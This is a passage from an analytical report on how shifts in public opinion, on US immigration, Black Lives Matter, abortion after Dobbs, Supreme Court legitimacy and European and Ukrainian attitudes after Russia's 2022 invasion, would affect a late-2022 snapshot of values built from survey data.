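The share of people who wanted more immigration reached a record 34% in the last year of Trump's first term, when policy was restrictive. The share who wanted less almost doubled under Biden, then fell by 25 points in the year Trump returned. Excluding "no opinion", answers moved by a normalized Wasserstein distance of about 0.09 between 2020 and 2022 and by another 0.15 by 2024, but the distance between 2020 and 2026 is only 0.02. A snapshot based on the July 2022 survey would have recorded opinion partway through a swing towards less immigration. That swing peaked in 2024 and had reversed by June 2025.

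Record illegal border crossings, as well as the change of president, may have contributed to the jump from 41% to 55% in the share wanting less immigration. Gallup's *Sharply More Americans Want to Curb Immigration to U.S.* notes that crossings reached record levels in late 2023, before the jump. The thermostat model can account for this, because people respond to the amount of immigration they think they are getting, whether it results from policy or events elsewhere. But crossings and government policy changed over much the same period, so these figures can't show how much each contributed. Opinion can also swing under one president. The share wanting less immigration rose from 41% in June 2001 to 58% that October, after the attacks of 11 September, then fell to 49% by the following June.

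Not everyone responded alike. Gallup's *Americans' Support for Immigration Down, Still Strong* reports that the share of Republicans who wanted less immigration fell from 88% in 2024 to 48% in 2026. Gallup suggests that some of them felt their party was now dealing with the problem. That is a thermostatic response, but it would also be expected if Republicans viewed the country's situation more favourably because their own party was in charge. In line with Gallup's national figures, a later survey found that Americans had become far less likely to regard immigration as a critical threat (Kafura, *Fewer Americans See Immigration as Critical Threat; Two-Thirds Back Citizenship Path*, November 2026).

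Answers to questions about a specific outcome can be much steadier. In each of Gallup's four surveys between 2018 and 2026, 81% to 85% of Americans supported a path to citizenship for immigrants brought to the country illegally as children. But support for hiring "significantly more" border agents fell from 76% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, after the government had stepped up enforcement. Answers about a fixed outcome can also change. Support for deporting all immigrants living in the country illegally rose from 37% in 2019 to 47% in 2024, then fell to 39% in 2026. Still, where a survey includes both kinds of question, a builder should prefer the one about what the policy should be over the one about whether there should be more or less of it.

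### Black Lives Matter after June 2020

Support for the Black Lives Matter movement, which campaigns against police violence towards Black people, changed much faster. On 25 May 2020 a police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, a Black man, and protests spread across the country. In June, 67% of US adults told Pew Research Center that they supported the movement. Support fell to 55% by September, and was 51% in 2023 and 52% in early 2025.

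A change of government cannot explain the initial fall in support, because Trump was president in both June and September 2020. Support may have dropped because attention to Floyd's death faded, or because the movement became more closely tied to one party as the election approached. The June survey came after the killing, so these figures don't show whether support returned to its earlier level or settled somewhat above it.

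This brief rise in support does little to distort a snapshot dated November 2022, because most of the decline had happened more than two years earlier. But filling a gap in the 2022 data with a survey from June 2020 would overstate support by more than ten points. A survey from September 2020 would probably be off by only a few points.

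## Abortion opinion before and after Dobbs

The upheaval over abortion came much closer to ChatGPT's release than the surge of support for Black Lives Matter, which had mostly faded two years before the release. On 2 May 2022 the news site Politico published a leaked draft of the Supreme Court's decision in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, a case about a Mississippi law that banned abortion after 15 weeks of pregnancy. The draft overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that had made abortion a constitutional right until a fetus could survive outside the womb, at roughly 24 weeks. The Court's final ruling, issued on 24 June, also overturned *Roe*.

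An American surveyed about abortion in April 2022 answered while Roe v. Wade, then almost fifty years old, still protected the right to abortion nationwide. By late May, people who followed the news expected the Supreme Court to overturn it, and by July the legality of abortion depended on the state.

### Gallup's peak and Pew's plateau

Gallup asks every May whether abortion should be legal under any circumstances, only under certain circumstances, or under none. It then asks people who choose the middle answer whether they mean most circumstances or only a few. Pew Research Center offers four answers in a single question: legal in all cases, legal in most, illegal in most, or illegal in all. The table combines the series from Gallup (2026) with Pew Research Center's *Views on abortion, 1995-2026*.

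| Year | Gallup: legal in all or most circumstances | Gallup: morally acceptable | Gallup: "pro-choice" | Pew: legal in all or most cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 38% | 42% | 46% | 61% |
| 2020 | 43% | 44% | 48% | 60% |
| 2021 | 45% | 47% | 49% | 59% |
| 2022 | 53% | 52% | 55% | 61% (March/April), 62% (June/July) |
| 2023 | 47% | 52% | 52% | 62% |
| 2024 | 51% | 54% | 54% | 63% |
| 2025 | 49% | 49% | 51% | – |
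| 2026 | 48% | 49% | 53% | 60% |

Gallup's 2022 interviews ran from the day the draft Dobbs opinion leaked until 22 May. For the first time since Gallup began asking the question in this form in 1994, a majority said abortion should be legal in all or most circumstances. That share was 53% in May 2022 and 48% in May 2026, only three points higher than in 2021, though Hogenboom-Jones, in *Dobbs' Lasting Impact on Abortion* (2026), describes the shift in Gallup's figures as "the new normal".

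Gallup interviews about 1,000 people each time, with a margin of error of four points, so either of those differences could be due to chance. Averages are more reliable. Support for legality averaged 42% from 2019 to 2021 and 49% from 2023 to 2026, a difference that is hard to explain by chance. Part of the increase probably continues an older trend. A straight line through the May readings from 2012 to 2021 rises by about half a point a year, and extending it gives an average of about 45% for 2023–2026. The remaining three or four points would then be due to Dobbs and everything else that happened after 2021. The May 2022 reading was another four points above the 2023–2026 average, which looks like a brief rise, a chance high, or both.

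Pew's figures show hardly any sudden change. They have stayed between 59% and 63% since 2019, and rose by only one point between the survey before the leak and the one in June and July 2022. *Majority of Americans Continue To Say Abortion Should Be Legal* (Hartig, Cerda and Kallo, 2026) describes the latest figure, 60%, as a return to the level before Dobbs. Its survey of 8,512 people has a margin of error of 1.4 points, so chance affects it much less than Gallup's.

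The two organisations' conclusions conflict partly because of their baselines. Gallup recorded unusually low support for legal abortion in 2019, which makes later years look high, while Pew's figure was already 61%. The questions also differ. Someone who would allow abortion for any reason in the first 12 weeks, but rarely afterwards, might choose "only a few circumstances" from Gallup and "legal in most cases" from Pew. Gallup interviews people by phone, while Pew's panel answers mainly online. Someone building a snapshot who compared Pew's figure for March 2022 with Gallup's for May would see an eight-point fall in support, although support rose in both series.

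Overall support for legal abortion can also stay steady while support within groups changes. Hartig and colleagues found that support among Republicans fell from 41% in 2024 to 36% in 2026, while support among Democrats has been at least 84% since 2022. Pew found no significant difference between men and women for much of the past two decades, but in 2026, 64% of women and 55% of men favoured legal abortion in all or most cases. Gallup found a wider gap, with 55% for women and 38% for men.

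### What changed between April and June 2022

The most detailed evidence on these weeks comes from Clark, Paluck and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*. They started with 2,133 people who had answered an online survey about the Court in April 2022, before the leak, and invited them back on 13 May and on 27 June, three days after the ruling. The last round had a 74% participation rate, and the panel produced 5,489 interviews in total. Clark and colleagues also surveyed a new national sample in each of the two later rounds, with 10,107 people in all, to guard against repeated questioning changing people's answers.

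The table gives the main changes in percentage points.

| Measure | Event tested | Panel | Fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for legal abortion | Ruling | No significant change | +2.6 |
| Belief that other Americans support legal abortion | Ruling | +2.4 | +2.0 |
| Support for overturning Roe | Leak | +3.0 | +6.4 |
| Democrats' view of the Court's legitimacy | Leak and ruling | −11.3 | −11.4 |
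| Republicans' view of the Court's legitimacy | Leak and ruling | +7.8 | +7.1 |

People's own views on whether abortion should be legal barely changed, and their moral opposition to it did not change significantly in either sample. But they became more likely to think that other Americans supported legal abortion, the opposite of what one would expect if the Court had persuaded the public. Clark and colleagues attribute this to news coverage and social media. Of the 21 polls they identified from the period, 20 found strong support for abortion rights, and Twitter users posted millions of messages about such polls. This explanation is plausible, but the study can't confirm it, because people who heard about the leak on social media already held different views from those who did not.

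Dartmouth and Stanford publicised the study with nearly opposite messages. Dartmouth's *Support Rises for Abortion Rights After High Court Ruling* (2023) emphasises the increase. In Stanford's *How the Supreme Court's Abortion Ruling Played*, Gilson (2023) writes that the ruling barely affected opinion, with about 60% in favour of legal abortion before and after. The Dartmouth article relies on the 2.6-point increase in the fresh samples, which the panel did not reproduce.

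Clark and colleagues first asked about people's own views on abortion in their mid-May 2022 survey, after the leak, so their study cannot show whether the leak changed those views. They compared the mid-May answers with answers from late June, whereas Gallup compared May 2022 with May 2021. The two results can both be right if support rose during the year before the leak or in the first days after it, because Gallup would have recorded that rise and Clark and colleagues would have started measuring too late.

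Pew's surveys help fill the gap because they cover the period from before the leak until around the ruling. They show a one-point rise, so the leak alone is unlikely to have moved national opinion by close to Gallup's eight points.

### The same people in the autumn

*Assessing the impact of the Dobbs v. Jackson decision on abortion attitudes* (Bueno, Mena-Meléndez and colleagues, 2025) has the data closest to the snapshot's date. Its 734 respondents chose among Pew's four answers on the legality of abortion in June 2022, before the ruling, and again between 17 October and 11 November. About 68% gave the same answer both times, 19% moved towards legality and 13% away from it.

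Much of this movement may come from people answering inconsistently. When Bueno and colleagues asked people whether their views had changed, only 3% of those who called themselves pro-life said they had become more supportive of legal abortion, yet 19% had moved that way on the repeated question. Among pro-choice respondents, 2% said they had become more opposed, while 12% had moved in that direction. People may forget a change of mind, but they may also waver between neighbouring answers such as "legal in most cases" and "legal in all cases".

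There was probably a small real shift towards legality, since 134 people moved towards it and 89 moved away. If people were only wavering, the two numbers should be about equal, and chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in a hundred tries. The shift need not have raised the share who favour legality in all or most cases, because a person who moves from "most" to "all" was already in that group. The June interviews also came after the leak, so this study, like that of Clark and colleagues, cannot detect any shift the leak had already caused.

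The respondents' explanations show how the ruling could change a person's answer without changing their moral beliefs. A 26-year-old woman who identified as pro-life wrote that she had not expected a strong reaction, but felt it was wrong to take away access to safe, legal abortions. Some people who said they had become more opposed to abortion wanted tighter rules rather than a complete ban.

### When the law changes the meaning of an answer

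Some survey questions about abortion use current law or access as the baseline. In January 2026 Pew asked whether getting an abortion in the respondent's area should be easier than it is now, harder, or about the same. Nationally, 32% chose easier, 27% harder and 38% about the same. At the time, 23% of Americans lived in states that banned nearly all abortions, 17% in states with limits of 20 weeks or less, and 60% in states with access at least as broad as before Dobbs. The 38% therefore combines support for a near-total ban in states like Alabama with support for broad access in states like California.

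The thermostat model from the previous section also applies to abortion. A woman who thinks abortion should be legal up to 15 weeks would have said the law was too loose under Roe, when the limit was about 24 weeks, and would say it was too strict if her state then banned abortion. A builder who stored both answers would wrongly record that she had changed her mind.

What people mean by "pro-choice" and "pro-life" can depend on the law. While Roe stood, people with mixed feelings could call themselves pro-life to express moral discomfort with abortion without supporting a ban. Gallup's *'Pro-Choice' Identification Rises to Near Record High in U.S.* reports a six-point rise in people identifying as "pro-choice" in May 2022, mostly among Democrats. In a passage quoted by NPR (2022), Gallup suggested that the threat to Roe may have led some ambivalent people who supported Roe to stop calling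 themselves "pro-life". Gallup also reported that national support for overturning Roe in the same poll was about the same as it had been since 2019. That fits a change in what the labels meant better than a change in opinion about the law.

After the Court overturned Roe on 24 June, the question about overturning it could only be about whether the Court had done right, rather than what it should do. Bueno and colleagues found that in the autumn 56% disagreed with the decision, but someone building a snapshot can't treat this as a later answer to the April question.

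Questions about when abortion should be legal also have this problem, but to a lesser degree. A man who in 2021 took "legal in most circumstances" to allow for a waiting period may, after Dobbs, give the same answer mainly to reject a ban. Questions about specific situations leave less room for reinterpretation. The Conversation (2022) reported that, after the ruling, support for legal abortion rose in all nine situations that a survey described, including a danger to the mother's life and a pregnancy she simply did not want. This is evidence that some people changed their opinions, not just their interpretation of the wording. But the article appeared a month after Dobbs, so it can't show whether the rise lasted.

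News events can affect even numerical answers to survey questions. Clark and colleagues asked at which week of pregnancy a fetus is viable, "that is, a human life". After the ruling, the average answer fell by about a week, from just over 15 weeks to just under 15. Mississippi's law set its limit at 15 weeks, and they suggest that the case fixed this number in people's minds.

### Whether people responded to their own state's law

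If opinion works like a thermostat, people in states with new restrictions should have moved furthest towards supporting legal abortion. Cartwright, Hussain and colleagues at the Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation that supports abortion rights, tested for such differences. They used surveys of people of reproductive age from 2019 to 2023 in Arizona and Wisconsin, where policies were more restrictive, and New Jersey, where they were less so. Their difference-in-differences method compares the change in one group with the change in the other. For example, if the share who think abortion is legal falls by 20 points in Arizona and by 5 in New Jersey, the estimated effect of living in Arizona is a 15-point fall.

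Compared with people in New Jersey, those in Arizona and Wisconsin became less likely to think that abortion was legal and easy to get. They had noticed the change in the law, but attitudes toward abortion became more supportive in both settings. Clark and colleagues also found no sign that opinion moved differently in states with laws set to take effect as soon as Roe fell, though their last survey came only days after the ruling.

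These results suggest that people were reacting more to national events than to the law where they lived. A builder therefore can't remove the effect of Dobbs by using only states where abortion stayed legal. Because the method isolates differences between states, it also can't show whether a rise they shared came from Dobbs or from a trend that would have continued anyway.

The political scientists Laurel Elder, Steven Greene and Mary-Kate Lizotte argue that Dobbs had a large and lasting effect on abortion opinion. *How Dobbs Increased Support for Abortion Rights*, an article summarising their 2026 book *Not Going Back*, argues that opinion was stable for almost half a century and then moved against the new restrictions. They report that more Americans now oppose any government regulation of abortion, and that women have become significantly more supportive of abortion rights than men. They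 also find that Democrats have replaced Republicans as the party whose voters care most about the issue. About a third of Republicans disagree with their party's position, which mattered less while Roe prevented bans.

The evidence cited for stable opinion before Dobbs is weaker than it looks. The share of Americans who wanted abortion to be legal under certain circumstances went from 54% in 1975 to 48% in 2021, and the share who wanted a complete ban went from 22% to 19%. But in Gallup's series, the share who wanted it to be legal under any circumstances rose from 21% in 1975 to 34% in 1992, fell to 22% by 2009, and was back up to 32% in 2021. Opinion was already moving before Dobbs, so not all of the present level can be a response to the ruling.

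Elder and colleagues write that the changes are not temporary. But Elder told Reid in an interview for *The American Prospect* that continued attempts to restrict abortion would keep opinion where it is. If so, the shift might fade without those attempts, and it has lasted to 2026 partly because conflict over the law continued for four more years.

### The lasting damage to the Court

Dobbs changed views of the Supreme Court much more than views of abortion. Political scientists distinguish "specific support", which is satisfaction with what the Court has been doing, from "diffuse support", which is loyalty to the institution even when it makes unwelcome decisions. Researchers measure diffuse support by asking whether people agree, for example, that it might be better to do away with the Court if it made many decisions that most people disagreed with. Earlier research had found that this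 loyalty hardly changed after unpopular rulings.

Gibson (2024), in *Do the Effects of Unpopular Supreme Court Rulings Linger?*, examined whether the Court's loss of public support after Dobbs lasted. In three surveys before the ruling, about 30% of respondents gave no supportive answer to any of three statements about the Court. After the ruling, the share was in the low 40s, and support had not recovered significantly by February 2023. The interviews after the ruling took place both before and after ChatGPT's release, so a late-2022 snapshot would almost certainly include the loss. In *The U.S. Supreme Court's Legitimacy* (2024), Gibson reports that support reached a new low in October 2023.

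Gibson compared separate samples instead of following the same people. Different survey companies also conducted the 2020 and October 2023 interviews, which could explain part of the difference in results. Clark and colleagues did follow the same people, and the Democrats in their panel lowered their ratings of the Court within three months, which supports the direction of the change Gibson found in that group. *Has the Supreme Court become just another political branch?*, which draws on an eight-wave panel and 18 national surveys, found little division between the parties in earlier years and a clear division in 2022 and 2023.

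Later polls conflict on whether confidence in the Court recovered after Dobbs. AP-NORC's *Confidence in the Supreme Court is increasing, but so are concerns* (2025) reports that the share of adults with at least some confidence in the Court rose from 56% just after Dobbs to 67% in July 2025. AP's *Republicans and independents have warmed on Supreme Court since 2022 abortion ruling* (2025) attributes the recovery to the two groups in its title. But Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Most Americans Support Checks on Presidential Power* reports that trust in the Court fell from 68% in 2019 to 41% in March 2025, and was still falling in the last ten months of that period.

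As with confidence in scientists, the choice of cut-off explains much of the gap between the AP-NORC and Annenberg levels. About a third of people gave the lowest answer in each survey, which was "hardly any confidence at all" for AP-NORC and no trust at all for Annenberg. Another 27% told Annenberg they had low trust, and many of them might have chosen "some confidence" in the AP-NORC survey. The cut-off does not explain why one series rose while the other fell, so it is unclear how much of the loss remains. A builder should record late 2022 as a time of low support for the Court without assuming it was permanent.

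### Snapshots from 2021, May 2022 and late 2022

A 2021 snapshot would record 45% support for legal abortion in all or most circumstances if it used Gallup, or 59% if it used Pew. Respondents answered while Roe was in force, so "pro-choice" and "pro-life" described positions within a system that protected abortion. The snapshot would also record support for the Court at its earlier, higher level.

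A snapshot taken in May 2022 would include Gallup's figure of 53%, the highest in the series. By then, the Court's standing among Democrats had fallen by 6.5 points in Clark and colleagues' panel, and it fell by nearly 5 more in June. The snapshot would capture reactions to a decision the Court had not yet issued and to state bans that had not yet taken effect.

Neither Gallup nor Pew measured opinion on abortion's legality in late 2022. Pew's figure was 62% in both June/July 2022 and 2023, which suggests that little changed in between, and the small shift that Bueno and colleagues found is consistent with that. A builder using Gallup would have to choose between the 53% of May 2022 and the 47% of May 2023, which falls after the cutoff. The May 2022 survey is closer to the snapshot's date than the 2021 survey, but it is no better as a guide to later opinion, because it is about four points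 above Gallup's 2023–2026 average and the 2021 survey is about four points below it.

The General Social Survey is an alternative, because it asks about abortion in specific situations, and NORC judged most of those questions less sensitive to the interview method. Anyone building a snapshot from the survey's 2022 round should keep each respondent's interview date and, if NORC grants access, their state. Later users will need both to tell which abortion law a respondent was living under.

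## The invasion of Ukraine and European opinion

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine gave researchers an unusually good chance to measure a period effect, because it began on a single morning while a major survey was under way. The European Social Survey (ESS) puts a common questionnaire to new national samples about every two years. In several countries, interviewers for its tenth round visited people both before and after 24 February 2022, so the round's averages for those countries mix answers from both periods. A builder who wants ESS data from before ChatGPT's release has to use this round, because the next one took place in 2023 and 2024.

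### Comparing the days before with the days after

Researchers call the method an "unexpected event during survey" design. They compare people who answered shortly before an event with people who answered shortly after it, and treat the difference as the event's effect. Klymak and Vlandas (2023), in *The Impact of Russia's Invasion on European Attitudes*, estimate it with a regression of this form:

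$$y_{ic} = \alpha + \beta\,\text{Invasion}_{ic} + \gamma X_{ic} + \delta_c + \varepsilon_{ic}$$

Here $y_{ic}$ is the answer of person $i$ in country $c$, and $\text{Invasion}_{ic}$ is 1 if that person answered after the invasion began and 0 otherwise. $X_{ic}$ contains characteristics such as age, education and income, $\delta_c$ is the country's starting level, and $\varepsilon_{ic}$ is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient $\beta$ is the estimated effect. If trust rose by 0.3 points among Greeks and by 0.1 among Norwegians, $\beta$ would fall between the two, and closer to the Greek figure if the survey had included more Greeks.

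For $\beta$ to measure the invasion's effect, people in the later group must have known about the invasion. They almost certainly did, since the attack began at about 5 a.m. Central European Time and led the morning news. The interview date must also be unrelated to people's opinions. Klymak and Vlandas point out that the ESS fixes interview dates in advance and does not change them in response to events. But the earlier and later groups still differed in some characteristics, so they reweighted the earlier group to match the later one. Reweighting cannot correct for anything the survey doesn't measure, such as how hard someone is to find at home.

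The design also assumes that nothing else changed opinion at the same time, and that people had not already reacted to warnings of an attack. Muhammad and Undzėnas (2025) checked for early reactions in *Entangled fates* and found that support for European unification had not changed before 24 February, although Western intelligence services had predicted the invasion.

Researchers have to choose how many days to include before and after the invasion. A short period leaves little time for other events, but it contains few interviews and can miss a reaction that takes weeks to develop. Over a longer period, the effect of the invasion itself is hard to separate from the effects of sanctions, rising energy prices and the arrival of refugees. Klymak and Vlandas used periods of 7 to 60 days. Their results therefore describe the spring of 2022, and anyone building a snapshot needs other evidence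 to tell whether the changes lasted until November.

### A small rise in political trust

The clearest short-term change was in trust. Klymak and Vlandas (2025), in *Conflict Abroad and Political Trust at Home*, analysed interviews from Belgium, Great Britain, Greece, Italy, Montenegro, the Netherlands, North Macedonia, Norway, Portugal and Switzerland. (They count eleven countries but list Norway twice.) In the 14-day comparison, trust in politicians was 0.21 points higher after the invasion, and trust in political parties 0.23 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 10. Average trust in each was about 3.6. Both effects peaked at about a month, which suggests a short rally like the one during the first lockdowns.

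Trust in national parliaments was also 0.21 points higher after the invasion in the raw figures, but the difference shrank to 0.08 once Klymak and Vlandas had reweighted the groups and adjusted for country and personal characteristics. A difference that small could be due to chance. Trust in national parliaments rose clearly only in comparisons of about four to seven weeks, and trust in the European Parliament did not change over any period.

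The results for politicians and parties also depend partly on Greece. Without the Greek interviews, they are no longer statistically significant in the 14-day and 21-day comparisons. Greeks may have reacted more strongly than others, or the remaining sample may have been too small to detect the same effect.

Even with Greece included, trust rose by only about 9% of a standard deviation. If nearly everyone who changed their answer moved upwards, this rise corresponds to a normalized Wasserstein distance of about 0.02, which Saha and colleagues would count as stable. The effect on a snapshot is smaller because only some of the interviews took place after the invasion. If half of a country's respondents were interviewed after the invasion, a 0.2-point rise among them would raise the national average by 0.1 points.

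### Two answers about democracy from the same survey

It is less clear whether the invasion made Europeans value democracy more. *Do wars abroad affect attitudes at home?* (Klymak and Vlandas, 2024) examined twelve attitudes in eight countries, the ten above except Belgium and Great Britain. After the invasion, people attached more importance to living in a democracy and were less willing to accept a strong leader who is above the law. Support for reducing income differences also rose. In the first month, people became more positive about immigration's effects on the economy and culture, and after that they became more willing to admit immigrants.

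In *The (null) effects of the Russian invasion of Ukraine on Europeans' attitudes*, Hernández and Ares (2023) applied the same design to the same survey in ten countries. They found no substantive effect on any of twelve attitudes towards democracy, including support for it, satisfaction with it and the importance people attach to particular democratic principles.

Both teams used the same interviews to study the same event, so their disagreement must come from their analysis. One likely reason is that they set different standards for what counts as an effect. Klymak and Vlandas used 90% confidence intervals, so chance alone would produce about one false effect among twelve attitudes in each comparison. Hernández and Ares asked whether the changes were large enough to matter. With several thousand respondents, a change of less than a tenth of a standard deviation can be statistically significant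 but too small to matter.

The choice of countries also affects the results. In their eight-country analysis, Klymak and Vlandas found that people became more positive about immigration's effect on the economy. When they added Belgium and Great Britain in a later article on trust, they found no significant effect on that opinion. The findings about democracy may also depend on which countries are included.

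These differences do not fully settle the matter, because Klymak and Vlandas also report a rise in satisfaction with democracy, where Hernández and Ares found none. But a builder can reasonably treat attitudes towards democracy in these countries as almost unaffected, since even the reported increases come from the first 60 days and are probably small. Higher trust in politicians doesn't contradict this, because people can rally behind their leaders in a crisis without changing their minds about how a country should choose them.

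### The rally around the European Union

Several studies found a quick rise in support for the European Union. *Rallying around the EU Flag* (Steiner, Berlinschi and colleagues, 2022) used an online survey that opened three days before the invasion, for students returning from Erasmus, the EU's exchange programme. Of the 1,087 students who took part, 606 answered before the invasion and 481 afterwards. The later group followed EU politics more closely, felt more attached to Europe, saw more benefits for their country in EU membership and supported further integration more strongly.

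This comparison is weaker than those based on the ESS because the students chose when to answer, and universities sent invitations on different days. Only five of the 40 Italian students answered before the invasion, compared with 95 of the 130 French students. Steiner and colleagues adjusted for nationality but could not adjust for whatever leads some students to reply at once and others to wait two weeks.

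Researchers who studied Erasmus students argue that the invasion should have raised support for the EU more in the whole population than among the students, who already favoured the EU and had less room to become more supportive. The effect in the whole population could also be smaller, since these students probably follow European news more closely than most people. Muhammad and Undzėnas found that support for European unification rose more among people with a strong interest in politics.

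Muhammad and Undzėnas used 2,434 European Social Survey interviews from 15 countries, conducted in the two weeks before the invasion and the two weeks after it. Support for unification rose, but returned to its earlier level after about three weeks. People who felt little attachment to Europe reacted as much as those who felt a lot. Muhammad and Undzėnas conclude that people were thinking about the practical advantages of a united Europe, not expressing a European identity. National identity may have mattered more in Spain, where Balcells, Tellez and Villamil (2023) found that the invasion made it more salient.

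### What lasted into 2023 and 2024

*War beyond borders* (2026) adds ESS round 11 to the comparison. It covers ten countries and groups the interviews by how long after the invasion they took place. Only one of the countries, Norway, borders Russia or Ukraine, and its border with Russia is a short one in the Arctic. The table shows how far average answers differed from those before the invasion, on scales from 0 to 10. A dagger marks differences that chance is unlikely to explain.

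| Attitude | First month | 1–3 months | 3–6 months | 6–18 months | Over 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European unification should go further | +0.14† | +0.31† | +0.50† | +0.21† | +0.24† |
| Emotional attachment to Europe | +0.10 | +0.16† | +0.10 | −0.01 | −0.09† |
| Immigration is good for the economy | +0.04 | −0.21† | +0.15† | −0.01 | −0.06† |
| Immigration is good for cultural life | +0.10 | −0.15† | +0.22† | −0.09† | −0.22† |

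Support for unification appears to have risen and stayed higher, which conflicts with the three-week rise that Muhammad and Undzėnas found. Most of the apparent increase comes from Montenegro, where average support rose from 3.8 in round 10 to 6.0 in round 11. With each of the ten countries counted equally, support rose by an average of 0.17 points, but without Montenegro it fell by 0.06. Support fell by about half a point in Ireland and by 0.4 in Italy, while it rose by 0.3 in the United Kingdom.

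Montenegrins' emotional attachment to Europe fell by a full point over the same period, which is hard to reconcile with the large rise in their support for unification. A builder should check the Montenegrin data for translation or coding errors before using either figure. Montenegro also accounts for about three-quarters of the average fall in attachment across the ten countries.

The ESS therefore gives little evidence of a lasting, general rise in support for European integration, and support fell in some countries closer to the war. Verdoes (2026), in *What Are the Consequences of the Russian Invasion on Ukrainian Society?*, used Hungary and Slovakia, which both border Ukraine, as a comparison group. Between the two rounds, support for further unification in this group fell by 0.7 points, and the share who would vote to stay in the EU fell by four points to 82%. In Norway, the share who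 would vote to join rose by ten points, although a clear majority still opposed membership.

Opinions on immigration worsened, recovered and then worsened again. The snapshot falls 6 to 18 months after the invasion, when opinions were close to their earlier level. By the last period they had fallen below it, most clearly on the question about cultural life. In Portugal, for example, the average on that question fell from 6.2 to 5.6 between the rounds. A snapshot from 2022 would therefore make Europeans look slightly more favourable to immigration than they were a year or two later. *War beyond borders* suggests that people may have grown less welcoming as they came to see refugees as permanent residents. But many other things had changed by then, and the data cannot show how much of the fall the war caused.

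General opinions on immigration may also be a poor guide to opinions on refugees. *Europeans' support for refugees of varying background is stable over time* reports an experiment with about 15,000 people in 15 countries in May and June 2022. Respondents chose between invented asylum seekers whose country of origin, religion and reasons for leaving varied at random. Support was stable, and people judged applicants much as they had in a similar experiment in 2016, after large numbers of Syrians had arrived. This stability during a refugee emergency is reassuring for a snapshot.

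### German opinion on defence

Opinions on defence changed far more than the attitudes measured in the ESS. Mader and Schoen (2023), in *No Zeitenwende (yet)*, tested whether German opinion had reached the *Zeitenwende*, or turning point, that Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced days after the invasion. They used a large online panel whose members answered the same questions before the war and again in May and October 2022.

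By May, support for more military spending was 26 percentage points higher than in July 2021. Support for a more confrontational policy towards Russia had risen by 16 points in a year. The share who wanted good relations with Vladimir Putin was 23 points lower than in 2017, when the panel had last answered that question.

Support for a confrontational policy towards China hardly changed, although the question was worded like the one about Russia. People's general principles on foreign policy also changed little. The share who accepted the use of military force in principle rose from 18% to 20%, and support for international cooperation rose by four points. People changed their minds about Russia and the army but kept most of the principles behind their earlier opinions, which resembles the contrast between attitudes and basic values during the pandemic.

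The October survey is especially useful because it began less than two months before ChatGPT's release. The rise in support for military spending had lasted. In May, 27% of panel members supported higher spending more strongly than before the invasion, and in October 24% still did. But the change on Russia policy was fading, as the share who had become more confrontational fell from 20% to 12%.

A German snapshot from late 2022 would therefore contain a large change in opinion on military spending and part of a temporary change on Russia policy. The second survey came only eight months after the invasion, so it cannot show whether the change on spending was permanent. Mader and Schoen say that a change must last for years to count as a turning point.

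Opinions about the war itself are even less suitable for freezing, because answers to questions such as whether to seek a quick settlement depend heavily on who seems to be winning. In June 2022, according to *Wars and elections*, by the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations, many Europeans favoured a quick settlement even if Ukraine lost territory. A year later, Ukrainian military successes and American leadership had changed European opinion.

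### Change within Ukraine

Ukraine is the hardest test of the idea that insecurity makes people more traditional. *Nothing Ever Happened?*, a preprint, compares ESS interviews from before the invasion with those from 2024, and adds a panel, the Life in War Survey. Most attitudes in 2024 were close to their pre-war levels. Trust in Ukrainian institutions and satisfaction with the government rose in 2022, but most of that increase had disappeared by late 2024. Most basic values and attitudes towards other groups were stable. People became more attached to their own group and prayed slightly more often.

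Verdoes used the same two ESS rounds but focused on daily life, national unity and international organisations, where some answers did change. Interviewers finished the first round on 8 February 2022, 16 days before the invasion, and carried out the second between April and July 2024.

| Measure in Ukraine | Change from early 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|
| Happiness (0–10) | −0.4 |
| Satisfaction with life (0–10) | −0.1, which chance could explain |
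| Emotional attachment to Ukraine (0–10) | +0.8 |
| Emotional attachment to Europe (0–10) | +1.2 |
| European unification should go further (0–10) | +0.9 |
| Trust in the United Nations (0–10) | −1.0 |
| Feels close to a political party | 34% → 11% |
| Would vote to join the EU | 68% → 83% |

Agreement that the country needs loyalty towards its leaders also rose, by almost one point on a five-point scale. The largest changes were in attitudes towards the nation, its leaders and its possible allies, while trust in other people did not change significantly. A snapshot of Ukrainian opinion from just before the invasion would have described most attitudes in 2024 fairly well, but understated support for joining the EU by 15 points.

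The two survey rounds cover somewhat different populations. The second left out occupied areas and places too dangerous for interviewers, and millions of people had fled the country. If people who left or lived near the front held different views, their absence could explain part of the measured change, or keep an average stable even though the views of those who stayed had changed. People may also have hesitated to criticise their leaders in wartime.

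Other Ukrainian surveys have similar problems. *Response to collective threat* draws on 2,053 interviews from the six days before the invasion and 1,007 from August 2022. The first group answered in person and the second by phone, so the change in interview method could account for some of the greater unity the study reports.

In *United in Trust*, Karakai, Hatsko and colleagues surveyed the same Ukrainians before and after February 2022 rather than comparing different samples. They found that trust in the European Parliament had risen, especially among people who had felt less European before the war. Verdoes found no significant change in that trust by 2024. The rise may have faded, or the people in the panel may have differed from those in the ESS samples.

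*Nothing Ever Happened?* also found that many individuals' answers changed even though the averages were stable. On most questions, people's answers before the war poorly predicted their answers during it, but roughly equal numbers moved up and down. Some of this movement may be the ordinary inconsistency that also appeared in repeated questions about abortion. If much of it is real, a snapshot can be accurate for the nation as a whole but wrong about many of its people, which matters for any AI system that uses stored answers to infer what a particular person or small group wants.

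### How little is known outside Europe

Klymak and Vlandas looked for other surveys that were under way when the invasion began and found two, a World Values Survey in Uruguay and an Arab Barometer survey in Jordan. Neither showed an effect on political trust. Earlier American interventions in Iraq and Syria had not affected political trust in Europe either. Klymak and Vlandas suggest that a foreign war has such effects only when it is close and the country under attack has a similar political system.

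Two countries are too few to test that explanation. The short comparisons are also unlikely to detect effects that reached poorer countries through food and fuel prices, because those effects would have taken months to develop. People outside Europe may also have understood the war differently, since ECFR found that many people in the global south disagreed with Europeans about it in 2023.

The World Values Survey cannot show how the invasion affected values in most countries, because their interviews had finished before it began. The snapshot's builder should not subtract a war effect estimated in Greece and Italy from answers given in India or Brazil. Where a country has interviews from both before and after 24 February 2022, as Czechia does, the builder can compare them directly. For other countries, the record should list the war's effect as unknown.

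## Deciding which changes lasted and which should count

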